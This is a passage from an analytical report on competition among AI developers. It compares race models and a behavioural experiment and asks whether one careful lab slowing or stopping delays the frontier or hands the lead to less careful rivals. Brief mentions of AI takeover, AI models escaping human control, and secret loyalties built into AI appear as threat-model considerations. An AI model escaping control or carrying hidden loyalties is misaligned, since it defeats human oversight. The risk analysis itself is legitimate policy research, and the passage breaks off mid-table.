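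The model also assumes that the labs start at the same point, choose a research share once and keep it until they finish. A real rival could wait to see whether a pause lasted, or speed up for two months and then ease off, but the model can't represent either. It also doesn't allow the chips of a lab that stops to go to its rivals. The model is therefore little help in judging a pause of a few weeks, and its results apply better to a lasting change of policy.

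### Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

In an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the danger depends on how much safety the winner gives up, and time plays no role. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing, from 0 if they don't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

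If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is

1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n

When e and µ are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If µ is 5, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, the probability is zero for any number of teams up to five.

When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble on low safety and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner among two. With µ at 1, however, the same change raises the probability from 56% to 72%.

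If every team knows the others' capabilities, more teams always mean more danger. The leader's level of safety is then its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, and the second team tends to be closer when there are more teams. This version is the most like today's AI industry, where public benchmarks show roughly who is ahead. As in the steady model, only the nearest rival matters, so nothing would change if the fourth-place team withdrew. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, adds that knowing each other's capabilities can reduce the danger when rivals are far apart, because they then compete less.

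The economist Mattias Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about numbers, that two competitors are the worst case. In this model, each player chooses how much to restrict a technology. Fewer restrictions make it more powerful, but a catastrophe follows if the least restricted version crosses an unknown threshold. In one example, the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, and a slight advantage usually decides who wins. By Polborn's formula, the probability of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is 42% with two players, 39% with three and 32% with five.

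With more players, taking a little more risk is less likely to change who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player as before. The result holds if winning is worth no more to any player than avoiding the catastrophe. Even so, a company that holds back alone lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the danger, because the least restrained player determines the danger for everyone.

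Polborn and Gan disagree mainly about what share of the danger a lab causes by going faster. In Gan's baseline, that share shrinks as more labs join, so each lab has less reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player causes all of the added risk, regardless of how many others there are. When Gan instead assumes that each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, the hurdle falls slightly once there are more than three labs, which is closer to Polborn's result.

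*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe if one of them succeeds. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. In an account by the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

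The model also predicts that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors will slow down too. A pause that the company can end at any time may not be convincing enough. If a company closed and its chips went to its rivals, the industry would have as much computing power as before but fewer firms, and by the model's logic the remaining firms would use more of that power for safety. So the transfer of chips, which shortens the delay in the random model, need not cancel the safety benefit.

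Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied races in which teams imitate whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe teams move s times as fast as safe ones but have a probability p of a setback that costs them everything. When the prize is large and near, there are three zones:

- If p is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe development is better for the teams as a group, and they choose it.
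- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe development is better, and they choose that.
- In between, they would all be better off safe but end up unsafe.

With unsafe teams 1.5 times as fast, the middle zone runs from 33% to 78% when there are two teams. The upper boundary rises with more teams, although Han and colleagues, who derived both boundaries for two teams, report that their results are robust to the number of teams. The upper boundary comes from comparing what safe and unsafe teams earn on average against every possible mix of rivals. For N teams, the same comparison replaces the 3 in the boundary's formula with N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), because a safe team wins a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe too. The middle zone then extends to 88% with three teams and 94% with five. Adding competitors doesn't change the best collective choice, but it makes that choice harder to reach.

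In most of these models, more rivals mean more danger when companies can see how close their competitors are or when a fixed supply of chips is split among more companies, but the models don't support this as a general rule. Both conditions roughly describe the AI industry in late 2026.

### Rivals that watch each other

Companies can also change speed in response to what they see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk generally grows as that firm gets further above it.

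If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome among strategies that depend on the firms' current positions. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, but pacing is. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, so the same two companies could either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

A leader that is pacing races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The follower meanwhile goes at full speed. Once they are level, both wait for safety if they are not too far above the threshold. So a follower that speeds up after the leader pauses is not necessarily trying to take over. If A leads by three months and pauses, B may catch up in three months and then stop too. The pace effect could then last much longer than A's lead, which is the most it could last if B carried on.

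How dangerous must racing be for two level firms to be better off pacing? Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Pacing beats racing for both firms if racing carries a hazard of at least

(1 − g) × (α − β)

For example, if racing together raises each firm's profit by 4% a month and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the hazard must be at least 2% a month. Whether each firm holds back also depends on what it could gain by pulling ahead alone.

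That gain is larger if rivals can't see it happening. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms' internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm that breaks the pause can build a longer lead before its rival responds. If a company built a new model during a joint pause and held it back for as long as Anthropic held back Mythos, its rivals might not notice for four months. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it doesn't show how much harder mutual restraint would be among five. It would probably be harder, since any of the five could break the pause and each would have to watch four others.

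### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that competitors weigh the danger correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited volunteers online, paired them up and asked each to play a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

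In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in every round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was further ahead at the end won a £2 bonus but risked losing all their earnings from the game. That risk was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

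Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be safer with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups, and the groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players did so 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation higher.

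The results about rivals come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest result is that players copied each other. In the most detailed versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one, provided the player's own last choice was safe and the two players were about level. For a player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time, that means choosing it about 65% of the time. In the statistical model planned in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

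The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34% in one version of the analysis and 27% in another. Only the first result was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.048). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In simpler versions that don't let the effect vary with previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

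The copying is more relevant to a company considering a slowdown, because it suggests that one developer's caution may encourage another's. But each player's choices depended on everything that had happened before, so the analysis can't establish that one player's choice caused the next. Players could slow down but not stop. Each player always had exactly one rival, so the experiment doesn't show how the number of rivals matters.

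The experiment also doesn't show how strongly a company would react. The players had a few pounds at stake, decided within two minutes and saw their opponent's exact position after every round. The risk fell only on the winner, whereas a catastrophe in the race models harms everyone. A company's decision involves executives, investors and engineers, takes several months, and is made with much less certain information about its rivals.

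Such experiments are better suited to checking whether people respond to incentives as a model assumes, and here they mostly didn't. In a simplified version of the game that Fernández Domingos and Han analysed, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% makes it best to start safe and then copy the opponent, instead of starting unsafe, but the real players hardly changed their behaviour. This is a reason to be cautious about the slowdown from 50% to 35% in Gan's model, which happens only if rivals balance a somewhat smaller gain from speed precisely against the danger. If rivals respond as weakly as the players did, the two-month delay would mostly disappear.

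## Weighing a change of leader against the delay

A slowdown that delays the frontier by two months could still do more harm than good if it puts a more careless company in front. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit of the delay depends partly on why the lead matters. The leader may reach a dangerous capability first, it may have months to spare for safety work, and other companies may copy its practices. These advantages all tend to shrink as rivals multiply or draw closer, but at different rates.

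### Reaching a critical capability first

A critical capability is a level of AI ability that could cause a catastrophe or help to prevent one. Being first to reach it matters most if the first developer's AI determines what happens afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues assumed this in their race model, where the probability of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in that model harms every firm equally, whoever causes it, so a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster.

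In the random model, where any developer can make the next breakthrough at any time, one of N equal developers has a 1/N chance of being first, which is 1/2 with one rival and 1/8 with seven. In the steady model, the leader always finishes first, however many rivals it has, unless it loses more time than its lead. Real leaders are somewhere between these two models. If two developers' finishing dates each have a typical error of two months, a three-month lead gives the leader about an 86% chance of finishing first, and a one-month lead gives it about 64%.

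### Months to spend on safety

A leading developer can also use its lead to pause for safety work. The plan in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* is for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead. The company continues until its AI systems are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough for that job. It keeps a little of the lead so that the AI systems can proceed carefully afterwards. The paper does not consider this plan safe, and describes an AI takeover as arguably still the most likely outcome.

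They also consider a more drastic option, in which the company stops improving its models, lets a rival overtake it and gives its safety work to whoever leads next. The company could then put all its resources into safety, and its sacrifice would show governments that it was serious. The new leader might not use the work, though they warn that a company has a selfish reason to believe it wouldn't. They doubt that chief executives would agree to fall behind.

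The time available depends on how far behind the nearest rival is, so it tends to shrink as the number of rivals grows. If the rivals' lags were independent and equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months, the leader's average lead over the closest one would be 12/N months, where N is the number of developers including the leader. That is six months with one rival, 2.4 with four and 1.5 with seven.

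The available time can be longer than the lead if the closest rival learns from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries' AI programmes, one six months behind the other. Ideas that spread from the leader account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stops, this help fades as the gap closes, and the follower needs about 12 months to catch up. In a simplified version with constant research speeds,

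catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's borrowed progress divided by its own progress when the leader stops. If the two are equal, u is 1 and the leader stays ahead for about 1.4 times its lead. If the follower borrows four fifths of its progress, u is 4 and the leader stays ahead for twice its lead.

In the full model, the leader can keep its lead indefinitely by devoting 0.86% of its computing power to capability research, because the follower's research is so slow. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI and Google DeepMind is much closer to the second case.

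A lead provides time for safety only if the leader is willing to slow down. Anthropic once promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the company has since reconsidered some of those commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some of the four companies cite competitors' actions.

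### Influencing other companies

Amodei's "race to the top" relies on other companies copying a careful one. The careful company can influence them through recruits, but also by publishing safety methods and by sharing detailed analyses of the risks to improve public oversight. He acknowledged in November 2026 that this works better when the company is at the front, where it also speeds up the field. He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supported the strategy overall.

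The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better practices, and draws others into both. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so improving them does not seem to justify racing to superintelligence, especially since, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example from second or joint first place. Mowshowitz likes the effect on recruitment but suspects that some candidates praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

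The two writers disagree about whether the extra influence from leading is worth the extra speed, and neither estimates how large that influence is. It is probably small when three companies are within two months of each other and keep trading the lead. Recruits also put less pressure on each company as the number of companies grows. If N companies, including Anthropic, are equally attractive, a candidate who turns down one of Anthropic's competitors has chosen Anthropic in one case out of N − 1, or every time with two companies and a quarter of the time with five. But there are also more companies to influence, so the total effect may not fall.

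Moving from first place to second is also different from stopping. A company that paused for six weeks would keep most of its influence and might even gain some by setting an example. If it stopped for good, it would fall further behind each month and eventually have little to offer recruits or customers.

### How much safer is the leader?

A change of leader matters only if the new leader and the old one differ in how careful they are. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published safety grades for nine companies, averaged from the judgements of seven outside experts. On a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33.

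The three companies closest to the frontier in December were therefore the three with the best grades. If Anthropic had stopped then, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would probably have taken the lead, rather than a company with a failing grade. On preparation for AI that threatens human survival, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and Google DeepMind got a D. Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors" catch up applies more to a long stop, or to several leading companies stopping at once.

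These grades measure companies' practices, not the probability that their AI causes a disaster, so they can't be converted into a difference in risk. They also change quickly. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

### Does the danger come from the first developer or from all of them?

Under first-developer risk, the danger depends only on the care taken by the first developer to reach a critical capability. Under every-developer risk, each developer that reaches that capability adds danger, so a careless developer is still a threat even if a careful one got there first. The two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about whether to stop a careful company.

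The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects to companies excusing dangerous work on the grounds that others would do it anyway. It argues that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's contribution should be between a third and a tenth of the total danger. If the total is an unacceptable risk of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

A commenter replied that one developer's contribution could be much smaller than that, and gave an example with three developers. Each has an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making that AI safe enough. All three are about equally likely to be first, and the first AI decides the outcome because a safe one would prevent later dangerous ones.

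With three developers, the chance that at least one builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Multiplying by the 90% chance that it is unsafe gives an 89.28% chance of disaster. With two developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96% and the chance of disaster is 86.4%. Removing the third developer lowers the chance of disaster by only 2.88 percentage points. The first developer adds 72 points and the second adds 14.4.

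This example assumes first-developer risk. Under every-developer risk, each developer has a 72% chance of causing a disaster (80% × 90%), and people are safe only if none of them does. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.28³, or 97.8%, with three developers and 92.2% with two. Removing one developer lowers the chance of disaster by 5.6 percentage points, about twice as much as under first-developer risk.

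The third developer adds little risk in either case because the first two would probably cause a disaster anyway. The post's author agreed but replied that simple division works better when the risk is smaller. The table below compares the commenter's numbers with a case in which each developer has a 90% chance of making its AI safe.

| Chance that each AI is safe | Whose risk counts | Three developers | Two developers | Difference |
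|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | The first developer's | 89.3% | 86.4% | 2.9 points |
| 10% | Every developer's | 97.8% | 92.2% | 5.6 points |
| 90% | The first developer's | 9.9% | 9.6% | 0.3 points |
| 90% | Every developer's | 22.1% | 15.4% | 6.8 points |

One developer accounts for almost a third of the danger in the last row, as the post's author had first reasoned, but hardly matters in the row above it.

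The author also pointed out that developers use similar technology, so their AI systems may all be safe or all be dangerous. Suppose the shared methods have a 10% chance of working for everyone and a 90% chance of failing for everyone. Under every-developer risk, a disaster happens if the methods fail and at least one developer builds the AI, so the probabilities of disaster are again 89.28% and 86.4%. The commenter's figures are therefore also correct for every-developer risk if the developers' methods succeed or fail together.

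The example leaves out the effect of competition on safety. If the remaining two developers felt less pressure and each one's chance of making its AI safe rose from 10% to 15%, removing the third would lower the danger under first-developer risk by 7.7 points instead of 2.9.

It also assumes that the developers are equally careful. Suppose instead that one has a 20% chance of making its AI safe and the others each have a 10% chance. Under first-developer risk, removing the more careful developer raises the chance of disaster slightly, from 86.0% to 86.4%. Under every-developer risk, removing it lowers the chance from 97.2% to 92.2%, because even that developer had an 80% chance of failing to make its AI safe.

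In the model of two countries, Gan found a much larger difference between the results of two similar assumptions. After both countries pause for 24 months, the probability of catastrophe is 7% if the danger ends when the first country finishes, for example because it then builds defences that protect everyone. The probability is 79% if each country's programme stays dangerous until that country has finished.

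First-developer risk becomes less plausible when rivals are close. A careful winner needs time to build defences or persuade others to adopt its methods. It might manage this with a year's lead, but if two rivals are three weeks behind, they may reach the same capability before it has made much progress. The argument for keeping a careful company in front is therefore weakest when many developers are near the frontier, even if that company is safer.

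### Comparing the two effects

Under first-developer risk, the delay and the change of leader can both be expressed as changes in the probability of disaster. Suppose that N equal developers are racing in the random model and that one is more careful. If the careful one is first, the probability of disaster is 10 percentage points lower than if a rival is. The effect of stopping the careful developer for good follows in four steps:

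1. It would have been first with probability 1/N, so losing it raises the average risk by 10/N points.
2. If the expected wait for the breakthrough is W months, stopping one developer delays it by W/(N − 1) months.
3. If each month of delay lowers the risk by m points, because safety research continues, the delay lowers it by m × W/(N − 1) points.
4. Stopping the careful developer therefore lowers the total risk only if

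m > 10 × (N − 1)/(N × W)

The table shows this threshold for two comparisons. In the first, the expected wait is 12 months regardless of the number of developers. In the second, each developer alone would need 36 months on average, so the expected wait with N developers is 36/N months. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured m or how much safer one company is than another.

| Developers | Added risk | Delay, 12-month wait | m must exceed | Delay, 36/N-month wait | m must exceed |
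|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 12 months | 0.42 | 18 months | 0.28 |
| 3 | 3.3 points | 6 months | 0.56 | 6 months | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2 points | 3 months | 0.67 | 1.8 months | 1.11 |
| 8 | 1.25 points | 1.7 months | 0.73 | 0.6 months | 1.94 |

Adding rivals reduces both the added risk and the delay. With a 12-month wait, going from two developers to eight divides the added risk by four and the delay by seven. The threshold rises, but it cannot exceed 10/12, or 0.83, however many rivals there are. If extra developers also shorten the wait, the same increase divides the delay by 28, and the threshold rises without limit as more developers join. In that case, a careful company in a crowded field has a much stronger reason to keep going.

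If someone is only revising the count of developers in the same industry, for example after deciding that some Chinese developers merely copy, the wait should stay the same. It should be shorter when comparing today's industry with a future one where new developers add their own chips and researchers. If new developers only took chips and staff from existing ones, the wait might hardly change.

The threshold also rises if something cancels part of the delay. With five developers and a 12-month wait, it is 0.67 points a month if nothing cancels any of the delay. It rises to 2.67 if everyone spends nine of those months waiting for the same new chips, and to 1.5 if half of the stopped developer's contribution moves to its rivals along with its chips. If all of that contribution moves, there is no delay, and stopping the careful developer only adds risk.

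In the random model, a short pause has the same threshold as a permanent stop. If one of five developers pauses for a month and a half, the breakthrough comes about nine days later, and risk rises by about 0.19 points because that developer is less likely to be first. Both figures are about a tenth of those for a permanent stop, so their ratio is the same.

In the steady model, a careful leader that pauses for less than its lead delays the frontier and stays in front, so any positive value of m justifies the pause. If the leader stops for good, it gives up the whole 10 points and delays the frontier by the length of its lead. To justify stopping, each month of delay must be worth at least 0.83 points with a 12-month lead, 3.3 with a three-month lead and 10 with a one-month lead.

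Anthropic in early December 2026 has two close rivals and a lead of at most a month, so the thresholds for a permanent stop would be 0.56 points a month in the random model, with a 12-month wait, and at least 10 points a month in the steady model. Whether progress is steady or random matters much more here than whether there are three developers or eight. In the steady model, a two- or three-week pause looks far better than a permanent stop if Anthropic's internal lead is at least that long.

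### Changing the 10 points

The thresholds are proportional to the assumed difference in risk. For five developers and a 12-month wait, m must exceed 0.33 if the careful developer is 5 points safer than its rivals, 1.33 if it is 20 points safer, and 2 if it is 30 points safer. If each developer alone would need 36 months, the thresholds are 0.56, 2.22 and 3.33.

If the slowed developer is no safer than the rest, the threshold is zero, so stopping it lowers the risk if delay helps at all. The benefit is small when there are many developers. With a 12-month wait and m at 1, stopping one of two equally careful developers lowers the risk by 12 points, while stopping one of eight lowers it by 1.7. If the slowed developer is more dangerous than its rivals, the change of leader also lowers the risk. With five developers, and the slowed one 10 points more dangerous than the others, the change of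 leader lowers it by 2 points.

A company can't just put its own opinion of its safety into the formula because, as Felstead pointed out, every lab may believe it is the careful one. If a company is equally likely to be 10 points safer or 10 points more dangerous than its rivals, the expected difference is zero, so the threshold is also zero.

Rivals also differ in how safe they are. Suppose a careful developer is 2 points safer than one rival and 18 points safer than another. In the random model, the two rivals are equally likely to benefit if the careful developer stops, so the added risk is the average difference, 10 points. In the steady model, only the runner-up matters, so the added risk is 2 or 18 points, depending on which rival is second. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety grades were close in July, so 10 points may overstate the added risk if the lead passed from one to the other.

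Gan's model of racing labs gives a sense of how large m could be. It implies that slowing all the labs by a month lowers the probability of catastrophe by roughly 2.1 percentage points if that probability is 75% at full speed, and by roughly 1.3 points if it is 25%. Both reductions exceed every threshold in the table for a 12-month wait. If there are eight developers and each would need 36 months alone, the 1.3-point reduction falls short of the threshold and the 2.1-point reduction barely exceeds it.

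A month of delay is also worth less as a pause gets longer. In Gan's model of two countries, assuming the danger ends when the first country finishes, a joint pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 27% in its first year, or 4.4 points a month. The second year is worth 1.7 points a month, the third 0.4 and the fourth less than 0.1. The monthly values for the first two years would exceed most of the thresholds in the table, and those for later years would exceed few or none. These values depend on safety research continuing during the pause. If the research achieved nothing, m could be zero or negative.

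### The same comparison under every-developer risk

Under every-developer risk, rivals that don't react reach the critical capability on the same dates as before and bring the same danger, so delaying the frontier doesn't make them safer. The benefit of stopping a developer is that it no longer adds its own danger.

Suppose each rival has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, the careful developer has a 20% chance, and all would eventually reach the capability. With three developers, stopping the careful one lowers the chance of disaster from 60.8% to 51%, or 9.8 points. With five developers the reduction is 4.8 points, and with eight it is 1.6. The benefit shrinks with more rivals here too, but stopping the careful developer adds risk only if the rivals become more dangerous or if it would have protected people from them.

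With three developers and the same numbers, stopping the careful one raises the risk by 3.3 points if first-developer risk is the right assumption, and lowers it by 9.8 points if every-developer risk is. For someone unsure which is right, and if the delay is ignored, keeping the careful developer in the race lowers the expected risk only if first-developer risk is at least about 75% likely to be the correct assumption. With eight developers, the threshold is 57%.

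### One project or several

Some people want to greatly reduce the number of developers rather than only slow one down. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which the whole West has a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Governments could create this project by merging the existing companies or shutting down all but the leader.

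One argument for a single project is that it would reduce racing between Western companies. Combining their chips might also increase America's lead over China, leaving more time to pause later. A single project would probably protect its models from theft better, since there would be fewer security systems that could fail and more money for each.

Forethought doubts that these benefits would be large. China might centralise its own development in response and try harder to steal American models. Pausing at the crucial moment might be politically harder if the government had created the project to beat China. Competition also encourages some caution, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

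The main argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to the rest of the world. It would also be closer to the US government. Forethought thinks this would increase the risk of a coup, partly because insiders could more easily build secret loyalties into the AI. It tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be harmful, but describes the balance as very unclear and thinks a project's design matters more than the number of projects.

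One critic compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and dangerous AI systems. If attack is easier than defence, a single dangerous ball can be catastrophic, and drawing a safe one three months earlier doesn't help much. The critic therefore wanted as few projects as possible, which is an argument from every-developer risk. The critic made a similar point about theft, using invented numbers. If thieves have a 50% chance of robbing a single project but a 33% chance of robbing each of three, then having three projects raises the chance of at least one theft from 50% to 70%.

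A defender of having several projects answered that one good project might save the rest by finding and sharing a way to make advanced AI safe, producing convincing evidence of danger, or showing that careful development is commercially possible. The critic doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors. The defender thought that one good project would outweigh a bad one for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons.

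Another objection was that concentrated power matters only if people still control the AI. Forethought puts the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many others do. It acknowledges that a higher estimate could make preventing an AI takeover more important than preventing concentration of power.

Stopping one of five companies leaves four, which concentrates power much less than Forethought's extreme case, but stopping one of two leaves a single company in control. In the random model, the two-company case is also where stopping a developer delays the frontier most. The defender of several projects later became more worried about racing and suggested that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

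## What changes when several developers slow together

The delays calculated so far come from slowing one developer while the others keep working. If some of the others stop too, each developer's effect changes. In the random model, N equal developers each provide one Nth of the total rate of success. When k of them stop for good, N − k remain, and

expected wait = W × N/(N − k)

where W is the wait with everyone working. The table uses five developers and a W of 12 months. The last column shows the total delay if the developers only pause together for a month and a half.

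| Developers stopped | Wait multiplied by | Expected wait | Delay added by the last to stop | Total delay from a 1.5-month joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 15 months | 3 months | 9 days |
| 2 | 1.67 | 20 months | 5 months | 18 days |
| 3 | 2.5 | 30 months | 10 months | 27 days |
| 4 | 5 | 60 months | 30 months | 36 days |

A company adds three months to the wait if it stops first and 30 months if it stops fourth. It removes the same amount of work either way, but after three others have stopped, that amount is half of the work still going on. For a short pause, the order hardly matters, and each company adds about nine days.

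In the steady model, a joint stop delays the frontier until the closest developer still working catches up. In early December 2026, Anthropic could have delayed the frontier by at most about a month by stopping alone. That limit would have been much the same if OpenAI had stopped too, because Google DeepMind was about as close behind. If all three had stopped, the limit would have risen to about three months, which was Moonshot's lag, or to two months if Meta was as close as the most favourable estimate puts it.

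### "Our slowdown makes no difference"

Suppose four of the five companies in the table each consider stopping for good, and each assumes that the others will carry on. Each calculates that its stopping would cause a delay of three months, which adds up to 12 months. Each estimate is correct if the other companies do carry on, but the sum is only a quarter of the 48-month delay that results if all four stop.

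A company also needs to consider whether its decision would change what the others do. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that stopping would persuade two rivals to stop as well. The expected delay is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 18, or six months, twice the figure for acting alone. But stopping could also shorten the wait. If two rivals were about to stop, but stayed in the race because the company's exit improved their chance of winning, the expected wait would be 15 months, instead of the 20 months if the company had continued and they had stopped.

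A company can be nearly right that its slowdown makes no difference if it is sure no rival will slow too, but badly wrong if its rivals are undecided. Gan's model of racing labs gives a similar result for risk. When one of three labs nearly stopped, risk fell by only 27% as much as it would under a common rule.

### When companies measure their risk against their rivals'

AI companies apply similar reasoning to safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the London research centre GovAI, examines the companies' safety policies. Thirteen organisations had published such policies by October 2025, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models add compared with competitors' models. A company that reasons this way may weaken its safeguards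 if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed this on the grounds that the added risk "attributable to us would be small". Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Its first policy, from 2023, had allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. OpenAI's April 2025 policy set more conditions. The company would have to rigorously confirm the rival's position, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Microsoft's and Amazon's policies are vaguer. They compare a model's dangers with those of other available tools, which may include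 rivals' models.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements reliably. A company would have to know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, but Anthropic had trouble telling whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had passed a danger threshold. It would also have to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and companies keep some safeguards secret.

Even with perfect information, total risk may rise. A second unsafe model gives a terrorist extra help unless the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it and gains nothing from using both. Harm to users' mental health grows with the number of people who use poorly protected models. If each unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two escapes is almost 2%.

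As in the earlier comparison of three developers, a company's contribution shrinks only when its rivals are already very dangerous. If five companies each have an independent 30% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 83%. The first company to eliminate its risk lowers that chance by seven percentage points, and the last lowers it by 30. The contributions grow with each company, as the delays in the table do.

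Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which safeguards could erode. In a "race to the bottom", one careless company sets the standard and the others quickly follow. OpenAI's condition would limit this but not prevent it, since one careless release would still allow every other company to lower its safeguards to just above that level. In the "boiling frog" case, each company makes changes that look harmless alone. If six companies each raise the total danger by 2% twice a year, it grows by 27% a year.

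The companies' reasoning has been compared to a case in which a worker worked at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold every owner liable.

The study covers written policies and gives no example of a company weakening its safeguards under them. But some companies have already cited competitors' actions when weakening their pledges to pause.

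### The companies' reply

The companies can answer that strict safeguards take time and money, so slowing down alone may only move customers and influence to rivals. The point that harm grows with the number of users even supports their case. Suppose a careful company's model harms 10 users in every million, stricter safeguards would lower that to 8, and a rival's model harms 20. If the safeguards cause more than a sixth of the careful company's users to leave for the rival, total harm goes up.

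How many would leave is uncertain, and Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can also attract customers, partners and staff. The reply also supports making a conditional promise more than it supports carrying on as before. A company that makes a promise like Anthropic's, to pause if its rivals verifiably pause, loses little if they refuse, but the promise then doesn't cause any delay.

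David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, rejected the idea of waiting for others. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without the government, and said that otherwise their appeals were a bid for favourable regulation or an election tactic (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If those two had stopped for good in early December, the delay would have been about a month at most in the steady model, where Google kept working, and eight months in the random model with five equal developers. The value of Sacks's test therefore depends on which model is more accurate.

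### Why more developers make agreement harder

The table below shows how three obstacles to a joint stop grow with the number of developers. It assumes that each developer independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, and that a holdout keeps working after all the others have stopped for good.

| Developers | Pairs of rivals that must trust each other | Chance that all agree | A holdout's chance of being first |
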